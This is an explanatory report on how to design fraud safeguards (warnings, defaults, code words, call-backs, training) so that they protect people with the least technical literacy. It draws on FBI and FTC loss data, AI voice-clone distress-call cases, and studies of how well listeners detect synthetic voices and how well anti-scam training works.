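# Designing AI safeguards around users with the least technical literacy

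## Whom must a safeguard work for, and what is it up against?

Safeguards against AI-enabled fraud are the warnings, blocks, delays and checks meant to stop criminals from taking people's money. Phone makers, telephone networks, banks and AI developers build them. Criminals were phoning people and pretending to be a grandson in trouble, a bank's security desk or the tax office long before they had AI. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposters in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency (FTC, 2026). Generative AI, software that produces text, images and speech on request, now lets criminals cheaply imitate a particular person's voice and write fluent, personal messages by the thousand.

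Most safeguards require the people they protect to do something, such as switch on a setting, read a warning or hang up on a caller. The binding user is the person whose limits determine whether a safeguard works. This is like the binding constraint in an optimisation problem, which is the limit that determines the best possible result, so loosening any other limit changes nothing. If a bank's warning already makes sense to everyone who half suspects a scam, making it clearer for them will not prevent any more scams.

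Which user is hardest to protect depends on the safeguard. For a warning in small type, it is someone with poor eyesight. For a fraud filter three menus deep, it is someone who has never opened the settings. It may also be a retired accountant who understands fraud well but has been on the phone with a practised liar for an hour.

### Four things that people run together

Age, technical literacy, cognitive impairment and sensory disability are different things, though talk of protecting "seniors" tends to mix them up. Technical literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use a device, understand its messages and change its settings. It varies widely at every age, and a 78-year-old network engineer may have much more of it than a 30-year-old who uses little besides two phone apps. Cognitive impairment, which can result from dementia or a stroke, weakens memory, attention or judgement, and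 most old people do not have it. Sensory disability means loss of hearing or sight.

Impairment and disability become more common with age, so they are easily confused with low technical literacy, but each makes safeguards fail in a different way. The FBI recommends a family code word, and the Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) repeats the advice. Relatives agree on a secret word and ask for it when one of them calls in distress. This requires no technical literacy, so it would suit someone who has never owned a smartphone, but it does not work for someone who cannot remember the word. A deaf customer who understands computers well still cannot hear a spoken alert, and a customer who hears it may not know what "remote access" means.

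Official statistics cannot separate these groups. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a tally from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, sorts complainants by age, state and type of crime. Its "60+" figures describe an age group and do not measure technical literacy.

### The stages of a scam

Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida, answered the phone and heard what sounded like her daughter crying. The caller described a car accident, legal trouble and a need for bail. Brightwell gave more than $15,000 in cash to a courier who came to her home, and discovered the fraud only when she spoke to her daughter. The Senate Aging Committee presents the voice as a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made from a recording of a particular person to sound like them. In a distress call like this one, a supposed relative, or someone speaking for one, claims an emergency and asks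 for money.

Her case has the five stages common to nearly all such scams: contact, story, isolation from advice, payment, and the disappearance of the money. AI affects some of these stages much more than others.

Scammers used to spend time personalizing each message, but AI can now do this for them. In research cited by the Senate Aging Committee, 54% of recipients clicked on phishing emails that AI had researched and written without human help. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic mass emails. According to the FBI, investment scammers now generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target.

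The story scammers tell has changed most. A voice-cloning system typically uses three neural networks in sequence. The first extracts the pitch, accent and rhythm of a voice from a sample, often a video on social media. The second combines those traits with the words the criminal wants spoken, and the third turns the result into sound. A few seconds of public audio can be enough. Fake video deceives victims in a similar way. Steve Beauchamp, 82, lost more than $690,000 after watching a fake Elon Musk promote an investment.

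Scammers isolate victims from anyone who might recognise the trick. In a distress call, urgency isolates the victim because there seems to be no time to ring anyone else. Romance and investment scams take weeks, and the scammer presents secrecy as a sign of intimacy or financial sophistication. AI plays a smaller part here, though chat software can presumably help one criminal keep many such relationships going. By the end of 2025, the FBI had contacted more than 8,100 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. The Senate Aging Committee reports that 77% of them did not know they were being scammed, and some were preparing to sell their homes to send more money.

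AI changes little at the payment stage. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal deceives the victim into making a bank transfer. Passwords and identity checks do not stop it, because the real customer is sending the money and using the correct password. Other victims pay in cash, gift cards, gold or cryptocurrency. The FBI recorded $389 million in losses through cryptocurrency kiosks, machines that turn banknotes into digital currency, and people over 60 lost $257 million of that.

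The money then usually goes quickly. The FTC (2025) describes an older consumer who saw a computer pop-up, called the "Microsoft Help Desk" number on it and wired $49,500 to a criminal's account. The consumer reported it quickly, the FBI contacted the receiving bank, and the full sum was still there to freeze. Few victims get that far. Jonathan Delozier of the news site HousingWire reported that in 2025 the FBI put elder fraud cases worth $65.4 million through this freezing process and froze $32.9 million. The $65.4 million is less than 1% of what people over 60 told the bureau they had lost that year. Cash handed to a courier can't be frozen this way, because there is no receiving bank to contact.

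A safeguard that acts on the payment works equally well whether a scammer clones a daughter's voice or imitates it without AI, while one that detects synthetic speech acts only on the story the scammer tells.

### What the loss figures can and cannot show

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of about $893 million. People over 60 filed 3,143 of these complaints and reported losing about $352 million, less than 5% of the roughly $7.7 billion they reported losing to internet crime of all kinds. Across all internet crime, their reported losses rose 59% from 2024 and their complaints rose 37%.

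Investment scams accounted for about $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI reports a little over $5 million in losses across all ages from distress scams, the crime that voice cloning has made famous, and it does not say how many of those calls used a cloned voice.

These counts err in both directions because the bureau labels a complaint "AI Related" whenever it refers to artificial intelligence. A victim who never learns that a caller's voice was synthetic will not mention AI, and people seldom have a recording of a two-minute phone call to test. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" fund gets the label even if the scammers used no AI. The FBI cites the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall as evidence that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. That may well be right, but the gap would be the same if most investment scammers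 still did not use AI.

Distress calls can also go uncounted for other reasons. AARP's *New FBI Report* explains that the FBI's centre collects reports of internet crime, whereas the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly. Someone scammed through a phone call and a courier may report it to the local police or to nobody. Each complaint also has only one crime type, so a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice could be counted as extortion.

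Fraud is also under-reported. According to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026), people aged 60 and over told the FTC they had lost about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, but the agency estimated their true losses at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. The agency acknowledges that the scale of under-reporting "is not well understood", especially for large losses, in a passage quoted in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026).

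The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The AI figure appears to be the FBI's count scaled up to account for unreported cases. If so, it has every fault of the FBI's method of labeling cases as AI-related. The GAO, Congress's auditor, has recommended that agencies develop a government-wide estimate and a definition of scams, but the FBI disagreed.

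The $5 million figure still gives a rough sense of proportion. Even if the true figure were a hundred times larger, at $500 million, it would be about half of what people over 60 alone reported losing to fake technical support. A detector that recognised every cloned voice but did nothing else would therefore not prevent most of the known losses.

### Deceived more often, or robbed of more?

In the FBI's figures for 2025, older people lost more money per complaint. The FBI reports the average for the oldest group; the averages for the other groups are losses divided by complaints.

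| Age of complainant | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

The average rises with every age band from the twenties onward, with no sudden jump at 60. Wealth is a better explanation than failing judgement, which is unlikely to explain the difference between people of 35 and people of 45. Novak also points to wealth, noting that baby boomers hold about 51% of American wealth and millennials 11%.

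Only 6% of older fraud victims in the FTC's 2025 data lost $100,000 or more, yet they account for 70% of the group's losses, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). The number of such victims rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025.

It is much harder to say whether older people fall for scams more often. They filed the most complaints with the FBI, but the "60 and over" band covers three decades or more, while most of the other age bands cover one. Rijo notes that the FTC received 469,597 fraud reports from this group, of which about 123,000, or roughly one in four, mentioned a financial loss. In 2018, older adults were also the least likely to report losing money to fraud, though their median loss was higher, according to a law firm's summary, Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Says Protecting Older Americans is One of Its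 "Top Priorities"*. Older people may be better at spotting scams, more willing to report near misses, or more ashamed to admit a loss.

The age comparison is also missing much of its data, because only about 46% of fraud reports to the FTC in 2025 gave an age. AARP compares $4.3 billion lost by people aged 50 and over with $2.3 billion lost by younger adults, but about $9 billion of the year's $15.9 billion total is not assigned to either age group.

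The type of scam matters more than any general rule about age. The FBI received 26,963 extortion complaints from people in their twenties and 9,111 from everyone over 60. But the FTC found that in 2024 people aged 60 and over were five times more likely than younger people to report losing money to a technical-support scam. Such a scam depends on a false message about the victim's own computer, so low technical literacy is an obvious possible explanation, but the agency measured only age. Cryptocurrency investment fraud took $2.8 billion from people over 60. A person who can barely use a computer can't buy and send cryptocurrency unless the scammer talks them through it, so some of the largest losses may well fall on people with a fair amount of technical skill.

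The Senate Aging Committee calls seniors "highly susceptible" to AI-enabled scams. Loss totals cannot establish that, because nobody knows how many scam attempts each age group received. Separating susceptibility from exposure requires an experiment that shows the same scam to people of different ages.

### How much protection does a safeguard give?

A safeguard stops a scam only if three things happen. It must be on, it must catch the attack, and the user must heed it while the scammer is coaching them. So:

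protection = share of users for whom it is on × share of attacks it catches × share of users who heed it while being coached

The default, the setting that applies when the user does nothing, largely determines the first share. The third share depends on the design. A passive warning only appears on the screen, while an active warning interrupts the task and requires a response. Researchers measure failure by the clickthrough rate, the share of warnings after which the user carries on. A bank can add an exit button (known in the experimental papers as a "call to action"), a prominent choice to cancel the payment, postpone it or call the bank. It can also let the customer name a trusted person whom the bank may contact or, in stronger versions, who must approve a payment.

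This example uses invented numbers to compare an accurate tool that users must find and switch on with a cruder one that is on by default.

| Safeguard and users | On | Catches | Heeded | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate opt-in tool, all users | 5% | 95% | 80% | 3.8% |
| Accurate opt-in tool, users with low technical literacy | 1% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Cruder default, all users | 98% | 50% | 40% | 19.6% |
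| Cruder default, users with low technical literacy | 98% | 50% | 30% | 14.7% |

The default protects about five times as many people as the opt-in tool overall, and about 26 times as many people with low technical literacy. Perfect detection would raise the opt-in tool's protection rate only from 3.8% to 4%, so its engineers could work for years on detection, the one factor that hardly affects how many people it protects.

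The multiplication is valid only if each share is measured within the right group: first attacks on users who have the tool on, then users it has alerted. This is why the hypothetical opt-in users heed their tool more often. People who seek out a fraud filter are probably warier than most, and some of them would have escaped the scam without it, so even 3.8% may overstate the tool's benefit.

When a safeguard requires no action from the user, its protection depends only on how many users have it on and how many attacks it catches. In the same invented setting, an automatic block that is on for 98% of users and catches only 30% of attacks protects 29.4% of users, more than either warning.

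The formula leaves out the burden on everyone else. Every safeguard adds friction (any step, question or wait that makes an action slower or harder), and every detector raises false alarms (warnings or blocks triggered by something legitimate). Suppose that 1,000 payments in a million are scams and that the crude default wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 500 scams and interrupts 9,990 legitimate payments, about 20 false alarms for each scam caught. If the safeguard is a block, some of those customers cannot pay a builder or a hospital that day. If it is a warning, they learn to dismiss it after seeing it repeatedly. This loss of attention, called habituation, reduces the third factor. If it halved the share of all users who heed the default, from 40% to 20%, protection would fall to 9.8%, which is still more than twice what the accurate opt-in tool provides.

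## Can the person who answers the phone recognise a cloned voice?

The person who answers a fake distress call has the first chance to stop the scam. A parent who could hear that the sobbing was synthetic would hang up, and the bank and the phone company would not need to intervene. Two recent cases give an idea of how long a parent gets to listen, and under what conditions.

### Two calls, step by step

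Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, lost $15,000 to a phone scam in July 2025. The call appeared to come from her daughter's number, according to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025), a local television report. A sobbing young woman said that she had hit a pregnant woman while texting at the wheel and that the police had taken her phone. A man claiming to be her lawyer then asked for bail in cash. He told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying this could affect her daughter's credit. She withdrew the money and, as he had instructed, put it in a box for the courier.

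In a second call, the caller said that the unborn child had died and that the family would not sue if Brightwell paid another $30,000. Her grandson had been with her the whole time and had panicked as much as she had, his mother wrote in a post quoted in The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*. He was on the phone with a family friend, who rang Brightwell with her real daughter, still at work, on the line.

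Nobody has established that AI produced the sobbing. Brightwell says nothing could have convinced her it was not her daughter, and the family believes the criminals cloned the voice from social media videos. But county detectives had not publicly confirmed any use of AI, according to FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, and none of the three news reports mentions a recording that anyone could test. The reports also differ on the caller's phone number. In FOX 13's version, the caller explained why she was ringing from a different one.

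Catalogues of AI harm have handled this uncertainty differently. *Sharon Brightwell*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, describes the scam as "alleged" to involve AI. The OECD's monitor lists it as an AI incident in *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), because press articles say the voice was a clone.

In her Senate testimony, *The Worst Day of My Life*, Deborah Del Mastro (2026) of Martinez, California, describes a phone call on 14 May 2026. A man asked whether her daughter had panic attacks, then put a crying, panicking voice on the line. He said he worked for a Mexican drug cartel and wanted $20,000. She left the house with the phone to her ear, mouthing to her husband that their daughter had been kidnapped. For five and a half hours the man directed her from shop to shop, making her keep the line open at the counters so he could listen. She and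 her husband, who joined her later, sent four payments totalling $5,400 to Mexico. Finally the man said he had released their daughter outside a supermarket and told them to call her, and when they did, she answered from work.

Arshad (2026) treats the voice as a clone in the Fortune report *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*. But Del Mastro never mentions AI in her testimony, and says only that it was her daughter's voice.

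| Stage | Brightwell | Del Mastro | Who or what could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone rings | Daughter's number or another one; reports differ | Number with no name | Phone or network |
| The voice | Sobbing, then a "lawyer" | Crying, then a "kidnapper" | The listener's ear; a code word |
| Isolation | Caller forbids her to tell the bank the reason | Caller forbids her to hang up | Anyone nearby with a free phone |
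| Payment | One cash withdrawal, then a courier | Four transfers from shop counters | Bank or shop staff; a delay |
| Further demands | $30,000 more | More transfers, over several hours | A call to the daughter |

Both frauds ended when the mother spoke to her real daughter, which would have ended them just as well in the first five minutes.

### How well people hear the difference

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) tested 604 listeners in two experiments. The study cloned the voices of 220 speakers living in the United States with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that sells instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Each clone needed only the speaker's recorded answers to two prompts. The study then recreated the speaker's other recordings in the cloned voice, which gave a real and a synthetic version of the same words.

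In the first experiment, 304 people heard two clips in a row, with different words, and said whether the same person was speaking. They were not told that some voices might be synthetic, which makes this experiment the closer match to a phone call. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For pairs of different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners were not just answering "same" to everything.

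The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real or AI-generated. They knew some clips were fake and had heard two examples of each kind beforehand. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than guessing on the clones.

At those rates, listening to the voice is a weak test of whether a call is genuine. Suppose half of all distress calls are fake. Of 100 fake calls, about 39 would sound real to these listeners, as would about 67 of 100 genuine calls. So 39 of the 106 calls that sound real, or 37%, would be fake. Listening lowers the risk from 50% to 37%, which is still too high to justify handing over $15,000.

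In a more recent experiment, players of an online game were less likely to accept genuine speech as real than players in 2021. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 players judge real recordings mixed with clips from 138 speech-generating systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in the 2021 version of the game (72.9%), but accepted only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. For fakes from commercial services, which any criminal can buy, the catch rate was 61.3%, very close to the figure for clones in the earlier study. Growing doubt can also do harm, because a grandmother who has learned to distrust voices may hang up on a grandson who really is in hospital.

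Listening for emotion seems, if anything, to make people worse at telling an AI voice from a human one. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people eight human and eight AI readings of the same scam scripts. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time. They took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, although the researchers had written the same "ums" into both versions. The experiment used only two human and two synthetic voices, none of them a clone of a particular person, so the below-chance score may depend a lot on how those two people read their lines. The listeners' reliance on emotion is more worrying than their score, because a distress call consists of little besides emotion.

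A mother has an advantage over all these listeners because she knows the voice, but it is unclear how much this helps. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people heard a clone of the voice of a university professor they knew and identified it correctly in only 37% of cases. For *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, using one person's cloned voice to call the other from a trusted number, and found the combination highly persuasive.

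Zhang, Xian and Schuab, in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, interviewed seven people about deepfake scams they had faced. Most had relied on familiar voices and social context instead of checking, and interviewees more readily believed impersonations of people they knew only moderately well. Closeness may therefore offer some protection, but it may also make people more vulnerable. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people drop their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know.

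### Do age and technical skill matter?

Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) report in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* that older people are easier to fool and that IT experience gives no advantage. Both findings come from one earlier experiment, the first version of the online game. Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) found in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* that accuracy among its 472 players declined steadily with age and was unrelated to how players rated their own IT experience. They suggested that younger people may have had more exposure to digital media, or that older people may have lost some of the high-frequency hearing that picks up manipulation. A designer would want to know which explanation is right, because practice might make up for less exposure but not for hearing loss.

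Later results do not repeat the decline. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, and Barrington and colleagues found no effect of the listener's age in either experiment. But we can infer little from these results about an 82-year-old with a hearing aid. The age comparison in the 2026 game runs from 18 to 49. Barrington and colleagues had listeners as old as 77, but the average was 35, so there can't have been many in their seventies. *VIPBench* (2026), a new dataset of human judgments about whether two recordings share a speaker, has the same gap. It had 1,290 listeners, and of those who filled in a questionnaire, 68% were between 18 and 34 and 90% rated their hearing as good or better.

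The evidence on technical skill is firmer, at least for adults under 50. In the 2026 game, self-rated IT experts had a median accuracy of about 72%, against 67% for everyone else, and novices did as well as the fairly skilled. The experts' advantage is real but small, since even someone who knows how voice cloning works still has to judge the voice by ear.

Knowing that scams exist is not enough either. Arshad describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who at first suspected phishing, then paid out about $25.6 million because the other people on a video call, all of them fakes, looked and sounded like colleagues. When a safeguard depends on recognising a voice, the binding user could be almost anyone.

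### What a real phone call takes away

Listeners in laboratory studies have an easier task than people answering the phone. Barrington and colleagues used clean audio sampled at 44 kHz, close to CD quality. A traditional phone line carries very little above 3.4 kHz, so it removes high frequencies that may contain traces of manipulation. Listeners can also blame a poor connection for anything that sounds odd.

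Background sound doesn't help listeners recognise a cloned voice. Many listeners in those experiments said they had used it as a clue, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy. Criminals can also add noise such as a siren to any voice, and the University of Florida's *Listen carefully* (2024), a study of 1,200 people, reports that synthetic background noise often fooled participants.

Crying makes the comparison harder. People recognise each other's voices by pitch, accent and rhythm, and sobbing distorts all of these. Few parents have heard a grown child sob recently, so they have little to compare it with. Brightwell said she still knew her daughter's cry, and perhaps she did, but a crying stranger might fool a parent without any AI. The laboratory listeners rarely confused two similar-sounding people, but those people were answering prompts in an ordinary voice.

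The listener also hears the voice only briefly. In both cases a man took over the call after the supposed daughter had spoken a little, and Del Mastro heard her again only about four hours later, for a single sentence. Barrington and colleagues found that people told real from synthetic speech more accurately when clips were longer and unscripted, and they suggest asking the caller open-ended questions. But in their other experiment, which asked whether two clips came from the same person, longer clips made listeners more likely to answer "same". That analysis pooled real and cloned pairs. Someone who asks herself "Is this my daughter?" instead of "Is this a machine?" may become more convinced the longer she listens.

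And the laboratory listeners had nothing else to do. They were not looking for their car keys, and nobody was threatening their children.

### Hanging up and calling back

The usual advice is therefore to ignore the voice and check the caller's identity some other way. The number on the screen can't confirm it, because caller numbers are trivial to fake (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2024, *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*). But faking a number changes only what the receiving phone displays, so if Brightwell had hung up and dialled the number she already had for her daughter, the call would have gone to her daughter's actual phone.

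People don't need to remember a number to call back if it is in the phone's contacts or on a card beside a landline, but they do need a lot of composure. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, tells people to hang up when in doubt, which means cutting off what sounds like their own child in trouble. Both callers had prepared for this. Brightwell's caller said the police had taken her daughter's phone, so ringing it seemed pointless. Del Mastro's caller told her that if they lost touch, she would not see her daughter again.

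During those hours, Del Mastro rang her husband to fetch her from a Walmart, where she had locked her keys in the car. So she had the means and the skill to ring her daughter too. She didn't, either out of fear or because she had no reason to doubt what she had heard, and better phone menus would not have changed that.

A second person can call without anyone having to hang up. Del Mastro's husband was at home with a working phone for the first part of the ordeal, but he didn't know what was happening. A family could agree that whoever is not on the call rings the person supposedly in trouble. The second person may be calmer than the one on the call, though bystanders can panic too, as Brightwell's grandson did. The family also needs more than one number to try, since a daughter at work may not pick up. In Brightwell's case, a friend finally made the connection.

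### Asking for a code word

A code word lets families check a caller's identity without a second call. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* advises them to share the word in person and memorise it, but concedes that asking relatives for a password is unnatural. The National Cybersecurity Alliance calls the safe word a tool "anyone can use".

A family code word involves no technology, but it may still be hard for the person to use. She has to remember the word, perhaps years after agreeing on it, and remember to ask for it while what sounds like her child is screaming. Then she has to treat a wrong answer as proof of fraud, although a real daughter who has just crashed her car might also forget the word. A relative can help her remember the word and when to ask for it by putting a card next to the landline, but the card won't help if she answers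 a mobile in a supermarket. She can also easily give the word away by prompting the caller ("Is it the dog's name?").

The rule also has to cover the "lawyer" who takes over the call, so that no one gets money without the agreed word. This is fairly easy to stick to in a bail story, since a real lawyer can pass a question on to the client. In a kidnapping story, it means arguing with a man who says he will hurt the person he claims to be holding, and many people would pay him even though they know the word.

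Few families seem to have a code word. In a Dutch survey of more than 1,000 people who help someone else with digital banking, one in six used a secret family password, according to *‘Coffee with mayo and onions’*, a press release from ABN AMRO, the bank that commissioned the survey. The share is probably lower among older people with no helper, since these families already have somebody paying attention. Code words could therefore protect at most about 17% of the families surveyed. If two thirds of those with a code word remembered to ask for it and refused to continue without it, a figure invented for illustration, about 11% would be protected.

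There is little evidence that code words work under pressure. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw them as the only immediate defence against family-emergency scams, and stressed that the word must be hard to guess. But they proposed this after the staged calls, and the researchers did not test it. The evidence for calling back is mostly stories like Brightwell's and Del Mastro's, in which contact with the real daughter, once made, exposed the scam.

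A trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit families with an older member, get their consent, have half of them agree on a word, and stage a distress call to everyone six months later. They would count how many people asked for the word, how many rang back and how many agreed to pay. The seven-pair study suggests that such calls are feasible on a small scale. But an ethical test call has to be milder than a real one, which would make asking for the word and ringing back look more effective than they are.

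### Blind and low-vision people

*Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio* (2024) reports that blind and sighted people detected cloned voices with comparable accuracy, even though blind people depend so much on hearing. Both groups listened for accents, inflection, breathing and emotion. Emotion misled the listeners in the scam-script experiment.

Blind and low-vision people do need the phone more than other users. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 of them, 11 totally blind, about proving their identity to government services. They often can't use websites that require a selfie or a photographed document, which leaves the phone as the option accessible to them. In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration moved to end phone verification for many services, then partly backed down after protests. Advising people to distrust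 the phone, or ending phone service, is therefore harder on these users than on others.

The people Oommen and Sharma interviewed saw AI as both a critical accessibility aid and a growing means of identity fraud. For them, a code word has a clear advantage against a cloned voice because a blind person can ask for it and judge the answer without a screen, a camera or a sighted helper. Like anyone else, they must still remember the word and have the nerve to ask for it.

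## Can training make up for low technical literacy?

People have to learn to ring back or ask for a code word, and teaching is the usual remedy when people lack a skill. Older Americans can already attend anti-scam talks in senior centres or take Money Smart for Older Adults, a course from two federal agencies, as Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*. Whether such teaching appears to work depends heavily on what researchers measure.

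### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Training can raise people's sensitivity, which is their ability to tell scams from honest messages, or shift their response bias, which is their tendency to answer "scam" whatever the message. Someone who throws away every letter from a bank will never fall for a fake one, even though they are no better at recognizing fakes.

Psychologists calculate both from the share of scams a person rejects (H) and the share of honest messages the person rejects (F). A function called z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then:

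sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing, and a negative c means they lean towards answering "scam". The first two rows below use average results from *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) for people who took an interactive lesson. The last row uses invented numbers.

| | Scams rejected, of 100 | Honest messages rejected, of 100 | Right answers, of 200 | d′ | c |
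|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 70 | 41 | 129 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| After: more suspicious | 81 | 54 | 127 | 0.78 | −0.49 |
| After: better judgement (invented) | 81 | 29 | 152 | 1.43 | −0.16 |

The real lesson left people with slightly fewer right answers than before. Researchers who counted only rejected scams would still call both lessons a success, because that count rose from 70 to 81 in each case.

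The experiment tested 106 students aged 18 to 34 and 108 adults aged 54 to 81. Everyone judged 24 emails, half of them scams. The interactive group then learned common signs of a scam, such as a wrong sender address, misspellings, urgency or a request for sensitive information, and had to find two of these signs in each of three sample emails. Another group only read the list, and a control group received no training. Everyone then judged 24 new emails.

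Neither lesson made either age group better at telling scams from honest emails, but both made people more suspicious. The bias measure c fell from −0.16 to −0.52 after the interactive lesson and from −0.19 to −0.40 after the reading, while it barely changed in the control group. After the interactive lesson, older people rejected 77% of scams, up from 70%, but accepted only 45% of honest emails, down from 56%.

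The lessons also made people more confident. After the interactive lesson, the more confident people were in their judgment of a legitimate email, the less likely that judgment was to be correct. The lesson on misspellings may soon do harm, because AI writes fluent messages and people who have learned to look for misspellings may trust a scam that has none.

Alberts and colleagues still consider the extra caution useful, comparing it to airport baggage screening, where searching an innocent bag does little harm compared with missing a dangerous item. That is reasonable if the suspicious reader only makes a phone call to check an honest email, but much less so if they delete an email about a hospital appointment. Honest messages also greatly outnumber scams. If 20 out of 1,000 emails were scams, then at the rates in the table, people would reject about two more scams after the lesson and 127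 more honest emails. People surely reject far fewer honest emails at home, where nobody has asked them to look for scams, but they still face the same trade-off between catching scams and rejecting honest emails.

The study provides little evidence about people with low technical literacy. It did not measure technical literacy, and its older participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online research.

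### Rehearsing a scam

Deng and colleagues had older people practise on a simulated scam using their tool ROLESafe, a chat program in which the AI model GPT-4o plays one of the characters. They tested it on 144 people aged 50 and over, recruited through a community centre in China. Two thirds had no schooling beyond middle school, so they were very different from online research volunteers. But all used digital devices in daily life, and more than half were in their fifties.

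Everyone first read the same material about investment and health fraud. Then 33 people played the victim and chatted with a simulated scammer, 40 played a helper who tried to talk a simulated victim out of the scam, and 35 observed by reading a finished conversation. The 36 people in the control group did nothing more.

In the test, participants read a scam conversation and ticked which of six warning signs it contained, such as a promise of high returns at low risk. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

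F1 = 2 × correct ticks ÷ (all ticks + signs actually present)

Helpers and victims scored significantly higher than the control group, while observers did not. A participant's group accounted for about 17% of the variation in ranked scores (the test statistic, 24.68, divided by one less than the number of participants), which psychologists would usually call a large effect.

F1 penalises wrong ticks only mildly. The researchers built each conversation around three of the six signs, so a participant who ticked all six would score 0.67, the same as one who ticked two correct signs and one wrong one. Every test conversation was also a scam, a deliberate choice because the researchers wanted to measure whether people could recognise particular tactics. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether the participants would now distrust a real financial adviser too.

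Helpers may have done best because they saw more of the material. The simulated scam revealed all three signs in 90% of conversations with helpers but only 35% of those with victims, mostly because the people playing victims lost interest or ended the chat. Ending the chat is the right response to a real scammer, but in the exercise it meant that people who kept talking got the most practice. Some helpers were suspicious of the exercise, and one insisted that the "victim" was another scammer.

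About a month later, 84 participants took a new version of the test, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The benefit may have faded, although the trained groups' scores had hardly fallen and the control group's had risen slightly. With only 17 to 31 people in each group, the follow-up could also have missed a real difference.

### What happens at work

Employers have run much larger trials of training against phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Usually, the employer sends fake phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

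In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, over eight months. Employees were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

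The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of staff clicked on a fake password notice, while 31% clicked on a fake change to the holiday policy. A criminal can therefore easily cancel out the benefit of training by switching to a more convincing story, which takes little effort to write with AI.

Even the 1.7-point drop may not reflect better judgement. The hospital counted only clicks on fake emails, so staff who had become wary of every link would have produced the same result.

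Staff completed only 24% of the lessons, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests than people who saw one without finishing it, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely to finish. Among staff who received a plain page of advice, those who completed more lessons went on to click more.

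In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied records of 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 fake emails between 2016 and 2020. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. After adjusting for lasting differences between people, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that mistakes without consequences may embolden people. Lessons that appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious email largely removed the effect.

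The researchers conclude that most repeat clicking comes from lasting differences between people, though the top of their range would be about two thirds of the raw gap. They mention low technical literacy as one possible cause but did not measure it. If they are right, the people who most need protection will keep clicking after the lesson. The researchers recommend continued attention to these people, along with technical safeguards.

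### How long the effect lasts

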